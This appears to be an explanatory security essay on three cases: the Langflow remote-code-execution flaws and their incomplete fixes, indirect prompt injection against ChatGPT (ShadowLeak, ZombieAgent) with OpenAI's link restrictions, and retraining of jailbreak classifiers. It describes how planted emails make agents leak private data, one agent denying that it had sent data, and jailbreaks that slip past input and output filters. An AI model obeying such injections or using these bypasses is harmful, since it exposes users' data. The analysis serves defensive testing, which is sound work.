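CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in one of Langflow's endpoints, the server addresses that each handle one kind of request. This endpoint checked the code that users wrote for their components, and as part of the check it executed each function's definition. Executing a definition doesn't run the function's body, but Python does evaluate some parts immediately, such as the default values of the function's inputs. An attacker could put code there and have the server run it without logging in.

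Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. Version 1.3.0, released on 31 March, required users to log in to reach the endpoint, but the endpoint still executed whatever code it received. Sunkavally saw little harm in that, since logged-in users could run code anyway, but his argument holds only if strangers can't log in.

### An endpoint that has to be public

In Langflow, a flow is an application built from connected components. The owner can make a flow public, for example to offer a chatbot to people without accounts. When a visitor uses a public flow, the server builds it from the definition the owner saved.

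The endpoint that did this also accepted an optional flow definition from the visitor. If the visitor sent one, the server built that flow and ran any Python code in it. This flaw, CVE-2026-33017, is a variant of the 2025 flaw because in both cases the server ran code sent by a stranger.

The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), recommends removing the optional definition, so that a public flow can run only what its owner saved. This is better than a login check, which would also have fixed the flaw but would have shut out the visitors that public flows are for. Removing the definition works whoever the visitor is and takes away nothing visitors need.

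The public endpoint also accepted a list of files without checking it properly, which let strangers read private files on the server. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* disclosed this flaw in August 2026, and version 1.11.2 fixed it. A reviewer who had checked every input to the endpoint in March, rather than only the one in the report, might have found the flaw five months earlier.

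### From disclosure to a working release

*depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) described the flaw and outlined the attack on 10 February 2026. The security researcher Aviral Srivastava reported the same flaw to Langflow on 26 February, according to *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (The Hacker News, 2026). The project published its advisory on 17 March.

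Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack on them to about 20 hours after the advisory was published. Attacks came from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, though Sysdig thinks four of these belonged to one operator. The most advanced attacker copied passwords and keys from the server. Langflow servers often hold keys to paid AI models, databases and cloud accounts, so a break-in can spread to those services.

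OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified eleven minutes after publication, contains a complete proof of concept. Sysdig writes that no public proof of concept existed and that the attackers worked from the advisory's description, but it may mean only that nobody had published a separate tool on GitHub. The 20 hours therefore measure how quickly attackers can adapt a published attack, which is easier than working one out from a description. Attacks may also have started sooner against servers Sysdig wasn't watching.

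When the advisory came out, no fixed release was available. Langflow then released version 1.8.2, whose release notes mentioned a fix for the flaw, and public vulnerability databases listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, found no fix among the code changes in 1.8.2. They then ran a public proof of concept, which worked against both the Python package and the official container image. Upgrading to 1.8.2 therefore apparently gave users no protection against the flaw.

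The attack failed against a development version, 1.9.0.dev18. The Hacker News had reported that the earlier dev8 contained the fix, but NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists every development version up to dev11 as vulnerable. The full release of 1.9.0 came on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). On 17 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) still listed no available solution.

Langflow's developers could have avoided the false announcement by running the proof of concept against the finished package before releasing it. This test, which Engelberg and Ouzan used, would have taken minutes.

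### CVE-2026-9198: a login check that anyone could pass

CVE-2026-9198 belongs to the same series of flaws, more directly than CVE-2026-33017 does, because it involves the endpoint that the developers fixed in 2025.

Langflow's auto-login setting was on by default. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), it gave anyone who could reach the server a 365-day administrator's token, which the server accepts as proof of login. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) explains that an attacker could then send this token to the code-checking endpoint and run code as before.

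On a server with default settings, an attacker therefore needed only one extra request to get past the 2025 fix. The fix did work on servers with auto-login switched off. Horizon3 had looked for attacks on servers that required a login, because most servers exposed to the internet required one. That was a sensible way to look for serious flaws, but anyone testing the fix should also have tried it with the default settings.

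The auto-login problem was public well before July. The March advisory for CVE-2026-33017 described how to use auto-login to obtain a token and then create a public flow with it. Someone who read it with the 2025 flaw in mind could have worked out the rest of the attack.

Version 1.10.1 fixed both parts of the attack. Langflow's code check now only compiles the code, which finds syntax errors without running it, according to IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026). This removed the cause of the 2025 flaw, fifteen months after Langflow added the login check. This change alone would not have protected servers with auto-login on, because an attacker with an administrator's token could still write a component and have Langflow run it in the normal way.

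Attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-9198 by early August, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026).

### Searching for variants after a fix

The variants developers find depend on how they describe the root cause of the first flaw. If Langflow's developers had described the 2025 flaw as a missing login check, they would have looked for other endpoints that lacked one by mistake. The public endpoint had no login check on purpose, so they could easily have dismissed it. They would have had to examine it too if they had described the flaw as text from a request reaching a command that executes Python.

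To look for this kind of flaw, a developer would list every command that executes text as code, then find every endpoint that can reach one of those commands. For each endpoint, the developer would check who can call it and whether the caller controls the text.

This takes a lot of work in Langflow. Levin points out that ordinary scanners produce mostly false alarms there, because the program is meant to run users' code. His company's AI tool instead started from the code that strangers could reach and traced their data until it found a way for that data to be executed. The company sells the tool, and one success doesn't show how many flaws it misses, but the approach suits a program like Langflow. OSV lists ten steps between the public endpoint and the command that ran the attacker's code, so a reviewer who read only the endpoint might have seen nothing wrong.

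Srivastava found the flaw while examining how the developers had fixed CVE-2025-3248, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The developers could have found it the same way in March 2025 if the public endpoint already existed. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected but gives the starting version as unknown, so it isn't certain that the endpoint existed then.

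If the developers added the endpoint later, a single search would have missed it, and they would have needed a test that runs before every release. The test would start a fresh server with default settings and, without logging in, send each endpoint harmless code that leaves a marker if it runs. If the marker appeared, the release would fail. The test would have to fill in optional inputs, since CVE-2026-33017 depended on one. It would also have to try any token the server issues without a login, a check that would have exposed CVE-2026-9198.

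A developer can also put the check next to the dangerous operation, so that every route goes through it. Langflow didn't do this for file uploads. According to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33309*, the fix for an earlier flaw checked file names in one part of a request, but the storage code still accepted any name. Uploads carried the name in a different part, so a logged-in attacker could write files anywhere on the server. A check in the storage code would have covered both parts. Langflow can't forbid code execution in the same way, but the function that executes code could reject any code that didn't come from a logged-in user or a saved flow.

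IBM disclosed more routes to code execution that summer. In July, its *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) again named the endpoints that build public flows. In August, IBM disclosed CVE-2026-19286, a flaw in a public endpoint that agents use to communicate with each other. Strangers could use it to run code if the operator had published an agent that required no login, according to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026). IBM's descriptions are too short to show whether these flaws had the same root cause, but a search that began with public endpoints would have had a good chance of finding them.

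### What attackers learn from a fix

The 2025 fix added a login requirement to one endpoint, so anyone reading the change could see which endpoint to attack. The developers merged it into the public code on 5 March, 26 days before they released version 1.3.0, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it. Sunkavally's timeline doesn't show that anyone did, but it lists an exploit that a third party published on 9 April, two days after the CVE became public.

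Srivastava's discovery shows that a fix can also lead people to flaws it leaves open. Help Net Security considers it possible, though less likely, that attackers found the public endpoint the same way.

AI tools can help with this work, which largely consists of comparing two versions of a program's code and testing guesses about the difference. There is little evidence of how much they speed it up. Sysdig cites figures from the Zero Day Clock project showing that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. But by 2023, when AI models were much weaker, attackers were already exploiting 44% of these vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure, so AI can't explain most of the fall. The figures also leave out vulnerabilities that nobody exploited.

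The US government has nevertheless shortened its deadlines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to deal with them. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that orders agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and lets them postpone others. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix flaws that meet all four of the directive's criteria, and that CISA issued the directive partly because AI is changing the time between disclosure and attack. This reason is a policy judgement rather than a measurement.

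| Langflow flaw | Added to CISA's catalogue | Deadline | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 14 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 |

The dates come from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), NVD, and, for the last row, the security company Field Effect and the hosting company Falcon Internet. The deadline for CVE-2026-33017 passed six days before version 1.9.0 came out, so agencies had to block the attack some other way, install a development version or stop using Langflow.

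### Testing longer or patching sooner

Suppose that an unpatched server has a 5% chance each day of a break-in, which would cost L. The available patch has a 2% chance of being defective, which would cost D, and one day of testing would halve that chance. Waiting a day then costs 0.05L on average and saves 0.01D. Testing pays only if

0.01D > 0.05L, or D > 5L.

If a break-in would cost $100,000, a defective patch would have to cost more than $500,000 to justify waiting a day. A break-in at a public Langflow server that runs a chatbot and holds the keys to a company's databases will usually cost more than an outage, so the operator should patch at once. The answer may be different for software like CrowdStrike's, where a defective update stopped millions of computers.

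A second day of testing is harder to justify. If it halves the remaining 1% chance of a defect, it reduces the expected loss by only 0.005D, while waiting still adds about 0.05L. D would now have to be about ten times L for the extra day to break even.

In practice the daily risk may be close to zero while only the reporter and the developers know about a flaw, then rise sharply on disclosure. A daily risk of 5% was probably too low for a Langflow server on the open internet on 18 March, but it may have been far too high for one inside a company network. The benefit of testing is also uneven over the day. Rerunning the proof of concept takes minutes and would have shown that version 1.8.2 didn't fix the flaw. Operators nearly always have time for that test, and often for a short canary release as well.

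Developers can test a fix most easily before they disclose the flaw. Langflow's developers published their advisory 28 days before the full release of 1.9.0, which gave attackers the details while users had no stable fix to install. Waiting for the release would not have kept the flaw secret, because Levin had already described it in February. The best option was probably a small emergency release that only removed the dangerous input, which may have been the plan for 1.8.2.

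### Temporary measures

A temporary measure can allow time for testing by lowering the daily risk. In the example above, if blocking the vulnerable endpoint cut the daily chance of a break-in from 5% to 0.5%, a day of testing would be worthwhile once D exceeded half of L. However, blocking the endpoint also takes every public flow offline, which hardly matters on a test server but may be unacceptable for a company whose customers use those flows.

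For CVE-2026-33017, Sysdig recommended blocking the endpoint or switching off public flows until there was a fixed version. It also advised operators to put Langflow behind a firewall or a separate login. The separate login would have helped against all three flaws in the table, because a stranger would have had to log in before reaching any endpoint. Operators should test these measures with the proof of concept, as they would test a patch.

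Safe Security's *CVE-2026-9198* recommends switching off auto-login and setting a real administrator's password, but warns that this won't stop every attacker. The tokens last for a year, so one that an attacker obtained before the change may still work.

Patches don't undo a theft either. CrowdSec describes another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, that let strangers read the secret key the server uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who had copied the key could keep making valid tokens after the upgrade, so CrowdSec tells operators to upgrade and then replace the key. Sysdig likewise advises replacing the passwords and keys on any Langflow server that was open to the internet. Attackers were still using CVE-2026-33017 in late June, more than two months after 1.9.0 came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026).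 Operators who patched late should assume someone may already have copied their keys.

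## ChatGPT's link restrictions: a guardrail fixed twice

The fixes to Keras, NVIDIA's toolkit and Langflow changed ordinary software, but in August 2025 OpenAI tightened a guardrail. It restricted which web addresses ChatGPT could open, because a stranger's email could make ChatGPT send out a user's private data. Less than two months later, the company that had reported the problem found a way around the restriction. OpenAI fixed this second problem in December.

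### How an email can make an agent leak data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The model receives both the user's request and this material as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. The user may not notice the instructions, which can be written in white text on a white background.

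An agent can leak data just by opening a link. A website's owner can see the full address of every page visitors request, so if the agent adds a user's name to the end of an address, the owner can read the name in the server's log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image.

The software developer Simon Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. An email assistant can hardly avoid the first two, because a mailbox is private and anyone can send messages to it. Willison therefore recommends restricting outside communication, which is usually the easiest to give up.

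### ShadowLeak and the August fix

Radware, a security company, found the flaw it named ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. A user who had connected Deep Research to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web only had to ask for research on the day's emails to trigger the attack. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a planted email then made the agent find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and send them to Radware's server as part of a URL.

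The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company whose employee used Deep Research couldn't have seen the leak on its own network. Outside researchers could test for it with their own server, as Radware did, but only OpenAI could watch everything that left its systems.

OpenAI already had a check for unsafe links. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, dates it to December 2023, months after he reported that ChatGPT could leak data by loading images. He later found ways around the check, and some of OpenAI's apps didn't have it. Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research opened directly, so, as with Langflow, one route lacked a protection that another had.

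Radware reports that the final version of its attack worked every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes what is clearly the same email but reports a 50% success rate. Radware had several versions of the email, so the two companies may have tested different ones, and neither says how many times it ran the attack. The difference hardly matters for testing the fix. Even at a 50% success rate, without a fix the attack would fail ten times in a row only about one time in a thousand, so ten failed replays would have been strong evidence that OpenAI had stopped this email.

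OpenAI did not tell Radware what it had changed. The best description is in Radware's next report, *ZombieAgent*, which explains that ChatGPT would now open an address only if it was exactly as received, and refused to add anything to it even when told to.

### ZombieAgent and the assumption that failed

The August fix was based on the assumption that an address can't carry private data if the agent doesn't change it. But the agent could still choose which addresses to open. In the new attack, the email supplied a list of complete addresses, each standing for one character. No single address contained anything private, but the agent opened them in the order that spelled out the data.

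If an attacker supplies N addresses, each choice can convey up to

log₂ N bits,

so 32 addresses give up to 5 bits per choice, enough to identify a letter of the alphabet. Even one address is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, since the agent can either open it or not. A rule about the content of addresses can't stop this kind of leak.

In 2023, Rehberger had already described using a separate address for each letter, so OpenAI could have tested for it before releasing the August fix.

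| | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Report to OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| Fix | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Publication | 18 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 |
| Features in the demonstration | Deep Research with Gmail and web browsing | ChatGPT with Gmail, shared files and memory |
| How the data left | In the text of an address | In the choice and order of addresses |

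The dates come from Radware, except for ShadowLeak's publication date, which comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Radware is inconsistent about which features ZombieAgent affected. The press release Radware (2026) sent to a news wire names Deep Research, while the version on Radware's site names all ChatGPT models. The technical report is the better source, and it covers ChatGPT's connections to outside services generally.

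ZombieAgent also got around a restriction on ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and then the service, which a test of both orders would have caught. An attacker could therefore use a shared file to plant a lasting instruction in memory to read the attacker's email at the start of later chats.

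### Checking links against a public index

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware didn't explain how the December fix worked. In January 2026, OpenAI described a new link check without mentioning ZombieAgent. The check would block the attack if the attacker's addresses weren't already in OpenAI's index, so it may well be the December fix or part of it.

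OpenAI builds the index with a crawler, a program that records public web pages, and gives the crawler no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the system prompts the agent to try another site or requests the user's permission. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain something the user said in it.

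OpenAI rejected a simpler list of trusted sites, partly because many trusted sites can forward a visitor to another site. Such lists can also go out of date. Willison describes how Salesforce's AI agent could still load images from a domain that Salesforce had let expire. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data through it.

OpenAI promises only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself", not that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. In March, OpenAI claimed more broadly that the check is designed to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. Comparing addresses with an index can't do that reliably, because the agent's choice among indexed addresses can still reveal information. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its technical paper. To exploit it, an attacker would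 need enough pages in the index, which the owner of a large website may already have.

Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or giving it a stored copy of the page the second time. This would make it harder to spell out long text, but each request to a new address could still leak a little.

For addresses outside the index, the protection depends on the user reading the warning. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings teach people to click through them. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among a coding agent's ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval. A link warning that displays the user's own data may work better, but it would be unwise to count on most users to stop an attack.

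### Other ways out, and Lockdown Mode

A link check does not stop data from leaving by other routes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak through the container where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked the container's direct internet connections, but the container could still look up the network addresses of websites. Those lookups travel to outside servers, and an attacker could hide data in them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said no. OpenAI says it had already found the problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

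A week earlier, OpenAI had introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people with especially sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This also closes the gap the index leaves, because the attacker cannot see which page the agent chose. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June.

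Users give up a lot in return, including Deep Research and the agent mode in which ChatGPT acts on websites. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that data may still leak with the setting on. Administrators of managed workspaces may allow apps that send data out. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still lead to a wrong answer.

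The setting also depends on the rest of the application. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Check Point bypassed it through ChatGPT's web page preview feature, and OpenAI fixed that flaw on 18 September 2026.

### Does each restriction invite the next attack?

The history of these fixes seems to support the view that blocking one form of attack merely prompts attackers to find another. Researchers could see from the August fix exactly which rule they had to get around. Radware reported ZombieAgent eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, and three days later it sent OpenAI an improved version that it says worked every time.

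Anthropic had a similar problem. Its Claude chatbot could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, six months after Radware published ZombieAgent, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used links on opened pages to make Claude spell out a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic, which said it already knew about the flaw, stopped Claude's tool from following links on the pages it opened.

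A counterargument is that each restriction makes attacks harder. Rehberger takes roughly this view of the index, saying that attacks have become more complex although the problem isn't solved. How much harder they become depends heavily on the restriction. After the August fix, an attacker had to write a list of addresses once and could reuse it on every victim. With the index, the attacker needs suitable pages that the crawler has already recorded, and with Lockdown Mode, a flaw somewhere else in the product. Nobody has published success rates across these changes, so the added difficulty is a matter of judgement.

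The August fix was incomplete, but there is no evidence that it created a new vulnerability. Releasing it quickly made sense because attackers could otherwise have kept using the easier ShadowLeak method, but OpenAI should have treated it as temporary. By March 2026, OpenAI was recommending a broader approach, in which developers assume that some manipulation will succeed and so limit the damage it can do. The company compares this to capping the refunds a customer service worker can give, which limits the loss even when a customer lies convincingly.

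### Testing that no private data leaves

Replaying the ShadowLeak email after the August fix would have shown that the email no longer worked. OpenAI also needed to test whether any private data could still leave without users' consent.

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of this kind of leak, provides a model for the set-up. It runs an agent entirely on local machines and gives it invented sensitive data. One server supplies hostile web pages, and another records outgoing requests that carry the data. The user always asks the agent to summarise a page, so the agent has no legitimate reason to send the data anywhere.

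A tester who only searched the outgoing requests for the secret would still miss ZombieAgent, because no single request contained it. A better test is to run the same task with two different secrets and compare everything that leaves the system. If the task doesn't require the secret, the outgoing traffic shouldn't depend on it:

P(traffic | secret A) = P(traffic | secret B).

Computer scientists call this non-interference. A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so the tester has to repeat the comparison. For example, the tester could pick one of the two secrets at random for each of 20 runs and ask a colleague who sees only the traffic to guess which secret was used. If nothing leaks, the colleague would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. For attacks that rarely work, a better method is to run the test hundreds of times and count any contact with the attacker's server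 as a failure.

The test can't cover every task. For example, an agent asked to find trains from home has to send something about where the user lives. The test also needs hostile inputs, because the August version would have passed if the test emails had been harmless. Those inputs should have included Rehberger's 2023 method. OpenAI could add new attacks from the automated attacker it built for its Atlas browser, and count any difference in the traffic as a successful attack.

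The regression suite should run these attacks through every feature that can send data out, including images, website lookups, page previews and connected apps, and should vary the order in which the features are used. Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the link check and may leave it out of new features. A test that monitors all outgoing traffic would catch the omission. The suite should also keep the original ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent emails and include some ordinary browsing tasks to check that ChatGPT can still do research.

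## Jailbreak filters: updating them without opening other gaps

Jailbreaks, which make a model break its rules, usually come from the user, unlike prompt injections, which come from a third party. OpenAI's link check compares an address with a list, so a developer can work out what it will block. Most jailbreak filters, however, are trained classifiers, and nobody can predict exactly how one will behave after retraining.

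Developers can retrain a filter against a new jailbreak within hours or days, and the measured gains are large. But the retrained filter may miss attacks the old one caught or refuse more harmless requests. Attackers can also trigger those refusals on purpose.

### How a filter scores text

A classifier guardrail is typically a small language model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each text a score, for example from 0 to 1, and blocks the text if the score reaches the operator's threshold. An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often rescoring it as each token appears so it can stop the answer partway through.

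As an illustration, suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 200 attacks a day.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 (20%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| 0.5 | 10 (5%) | 4,000 (0.4%) |
| 0.3 | 4 (2%) | 20,000 (2%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 30 more attacks and blocks 3,500 more harmless requests, or about 117 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it again to 0.3 stops only six more attacks and blocks nearly 2,700 more harmless requests for each one. Attacks are so rare that even at 0.5, fewer than one in twenty blocked requests is an attack.

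Lowering a jailbreak filter's threshold makes it miss fewer attacks but block more harmless requests. Retraining is supposed to make the filter miss fewer attacks while blocking the same number of harmless requests. A developer who announces that missed attacks fell from ten to four may have retrained the filter well or just lowered the threshold. To tell the difference, a tester has to compare the two versions at the same false positive rate.

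### Rapid response: retraining from one example

People had broken even strong new defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that developers accept some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and quickly retrain the filter to block each new kind.

At first a developer may have only one example of a new attack, and a filter trained on that example may learn little beyond it. The researchers had a language model write more attacks in the same style, aimed at different harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack, combined the results with an equal number of harmless requests, and retrained Llama Guard 2, a filter whose weights Meta publishes. Then they reset the filter's threshold so that it refused the same share of their harmless training requests as before.

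The researchers tested six types of jailbreak against three language models. These included encoding a request in a cipher and escalating gradually over a conversation. For each type, the "seen" test used the same technique as in training, but with new harmful requests. The "unseen" test used a variant kept out of training, such as a different cipher.

After one example of each attack type, the retrained filter cut the success rate of seen attacks by 99.6% on average and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The team also had a language model write text patterns to block, which worked well on seen attacks but much less well on the variants. Keras's early fixes failed in a similar way, blocking the reported route but leaving others open.

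Without the generated examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000 attempts. In the version without generated examples, they repeated the original attack until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

These results are from 2024 and cover models and attacks that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The unseen attacks were also variants of the same six types, so the test shows that a filter can generalise from one cipher to another, but not that it will stop a kind of attack nobody has recorded.

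Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could find harmful answers by checking outputs afterwards, but a developer can't train on a jailbreak that no one notices. They acknowledge that the method suits misuse that takes many exchanges. If a single answer can cause serious harm, retraining comes too late.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

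Three of the five researchers also worked on Anthropic's next system, which generates most of its training examples before anyone attacks it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model writes requests and answers for each topic, and the developers create variations by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

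The paper describes two versions, and each achieved some of its best results. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, but no submission obtained answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

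The improved version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, but the human attackers never targeted it. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic applied the improved methods to the prototype's wider range of topics, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38 figure it emphasised.

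Willison was disappointed that the bounty required one "universal" jailbreak for all the questions, because a jailbreak that works on only some of them also reveals a gap. Nine submissions answered more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail.

Sharma and colleagues argue that building such a weapon takes many steps, so partial success is worth much less. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is reasonable if the attacker needs help with every step and the steps are independent, as the model assumes, but someone stuck on one step needs only one answer. Partial jailbreaks are also useful for testing, since they show developers where a complete one may appear.

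Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme. The earlier paper describes no success against the prototype, so the jailbreak probably came from Anthropic's public demonstration of 3 to 10 February 2025, which The Decoder reported.

### A gap between two filters

The 2025 system had one filter for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both. Some split a request into pieces and scattered them through harmless-looking material. Others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request. Anthropic had trained the input filter to catch attempts to set up a code, but once an attacker got past it, the output filter was checking an answer that appeared harmless.

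A test made of attacks in which neither half looks harmful alone would have exposed the gap. How serious the gap is depends partly on how much the disguise worsens the model's answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The difference between the two disguises is a bad sign, because an attacker can look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

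Anthropic's fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more computing power than the two older filters, so the team next tried a two-stage system. A classifier that uses little computing power screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier.

In the final system, the cheap stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model already calculates while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

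final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The table compares the four designs. Here, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

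| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

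The new design reduced the refusal rate by about a third, from 0.073% for the old design, which the team rebuilt for this comparison, to 0.05%. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. Most of that drop must have come from other changes, such as different training, thresholds or traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version it replaced.

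The evidence that the final design is more secure is encouraging but weak. If the old and final designs had been equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of the final one doing at least this much better. That calculation treats every query as equally likely to succeed, a generous assumption because Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty rules partway through.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version had not found one either, but experts working outside the bounty then found several, with considerable effort and automated tools.

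### Old attacks that work again

Retraining changes how a filter scores every text, including attacks it already blocked. Resetting the threshold can also let an old attack through, even if the attack's score stays the same. Suppose an attack scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.60, so the filter blocks it. After retraining, the filter gives many harmless requests higher scores, so the developer raises the threshold to 0.70 to keep refusals steady. The old attack still scores 0.62 and now gets through.

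Peng and colleagues report averages by model and by type of attack. These averages can hide such cases, so testers also need the attack-by-attack comparison described earlier.

Replacing a filter has similar risks. The exchange classifier did better overall than the two filters it replaced, but the old output filter may have caught some attacks that the new classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could run both for extra protection. They chose to use the exchange classifier alone, which is defensible given the compute needed to run both. With that design, every attack that the output filter stopped needs to be rerun against the new classifier.

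In a staged system, testers should also record which stage caught each attack. If the probe gives an attack a low score, the attack never reaches the larger classifier. The probe also depends on the main model's internal numbers. A new version of the main model will change those numbers, so the developer should expect to retrain the probe and repeat the tests even if nobody meant to update the filter.

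### Refusing harmless requests

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose a filter blocks 500 of a million harmless requests, or 0.05%. If 10,000 of the million requests are about chemistry and the filter blocks 400 of those, people asking about chemistry have 4% of their chemistry requests refused.

Something like this happened with both generations of Anthropic's filters. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, and the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The probe screens all traffic in the final system. Combining it with the larger classifier may correct some of these errors, but the overall refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't show how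 many.

Automatically generated training data can make the problem worse. Peng and colleagues show that their language model sometimes left out the harmful part of an attack when imitating it. One generated "attack" was a question about how to build an emergency warning signal from household materials. If a developer trains the filter on such examples labeled "harmful", it learns to refuse reasonable questions. A person or a second model should check a sample of the generated data before training.

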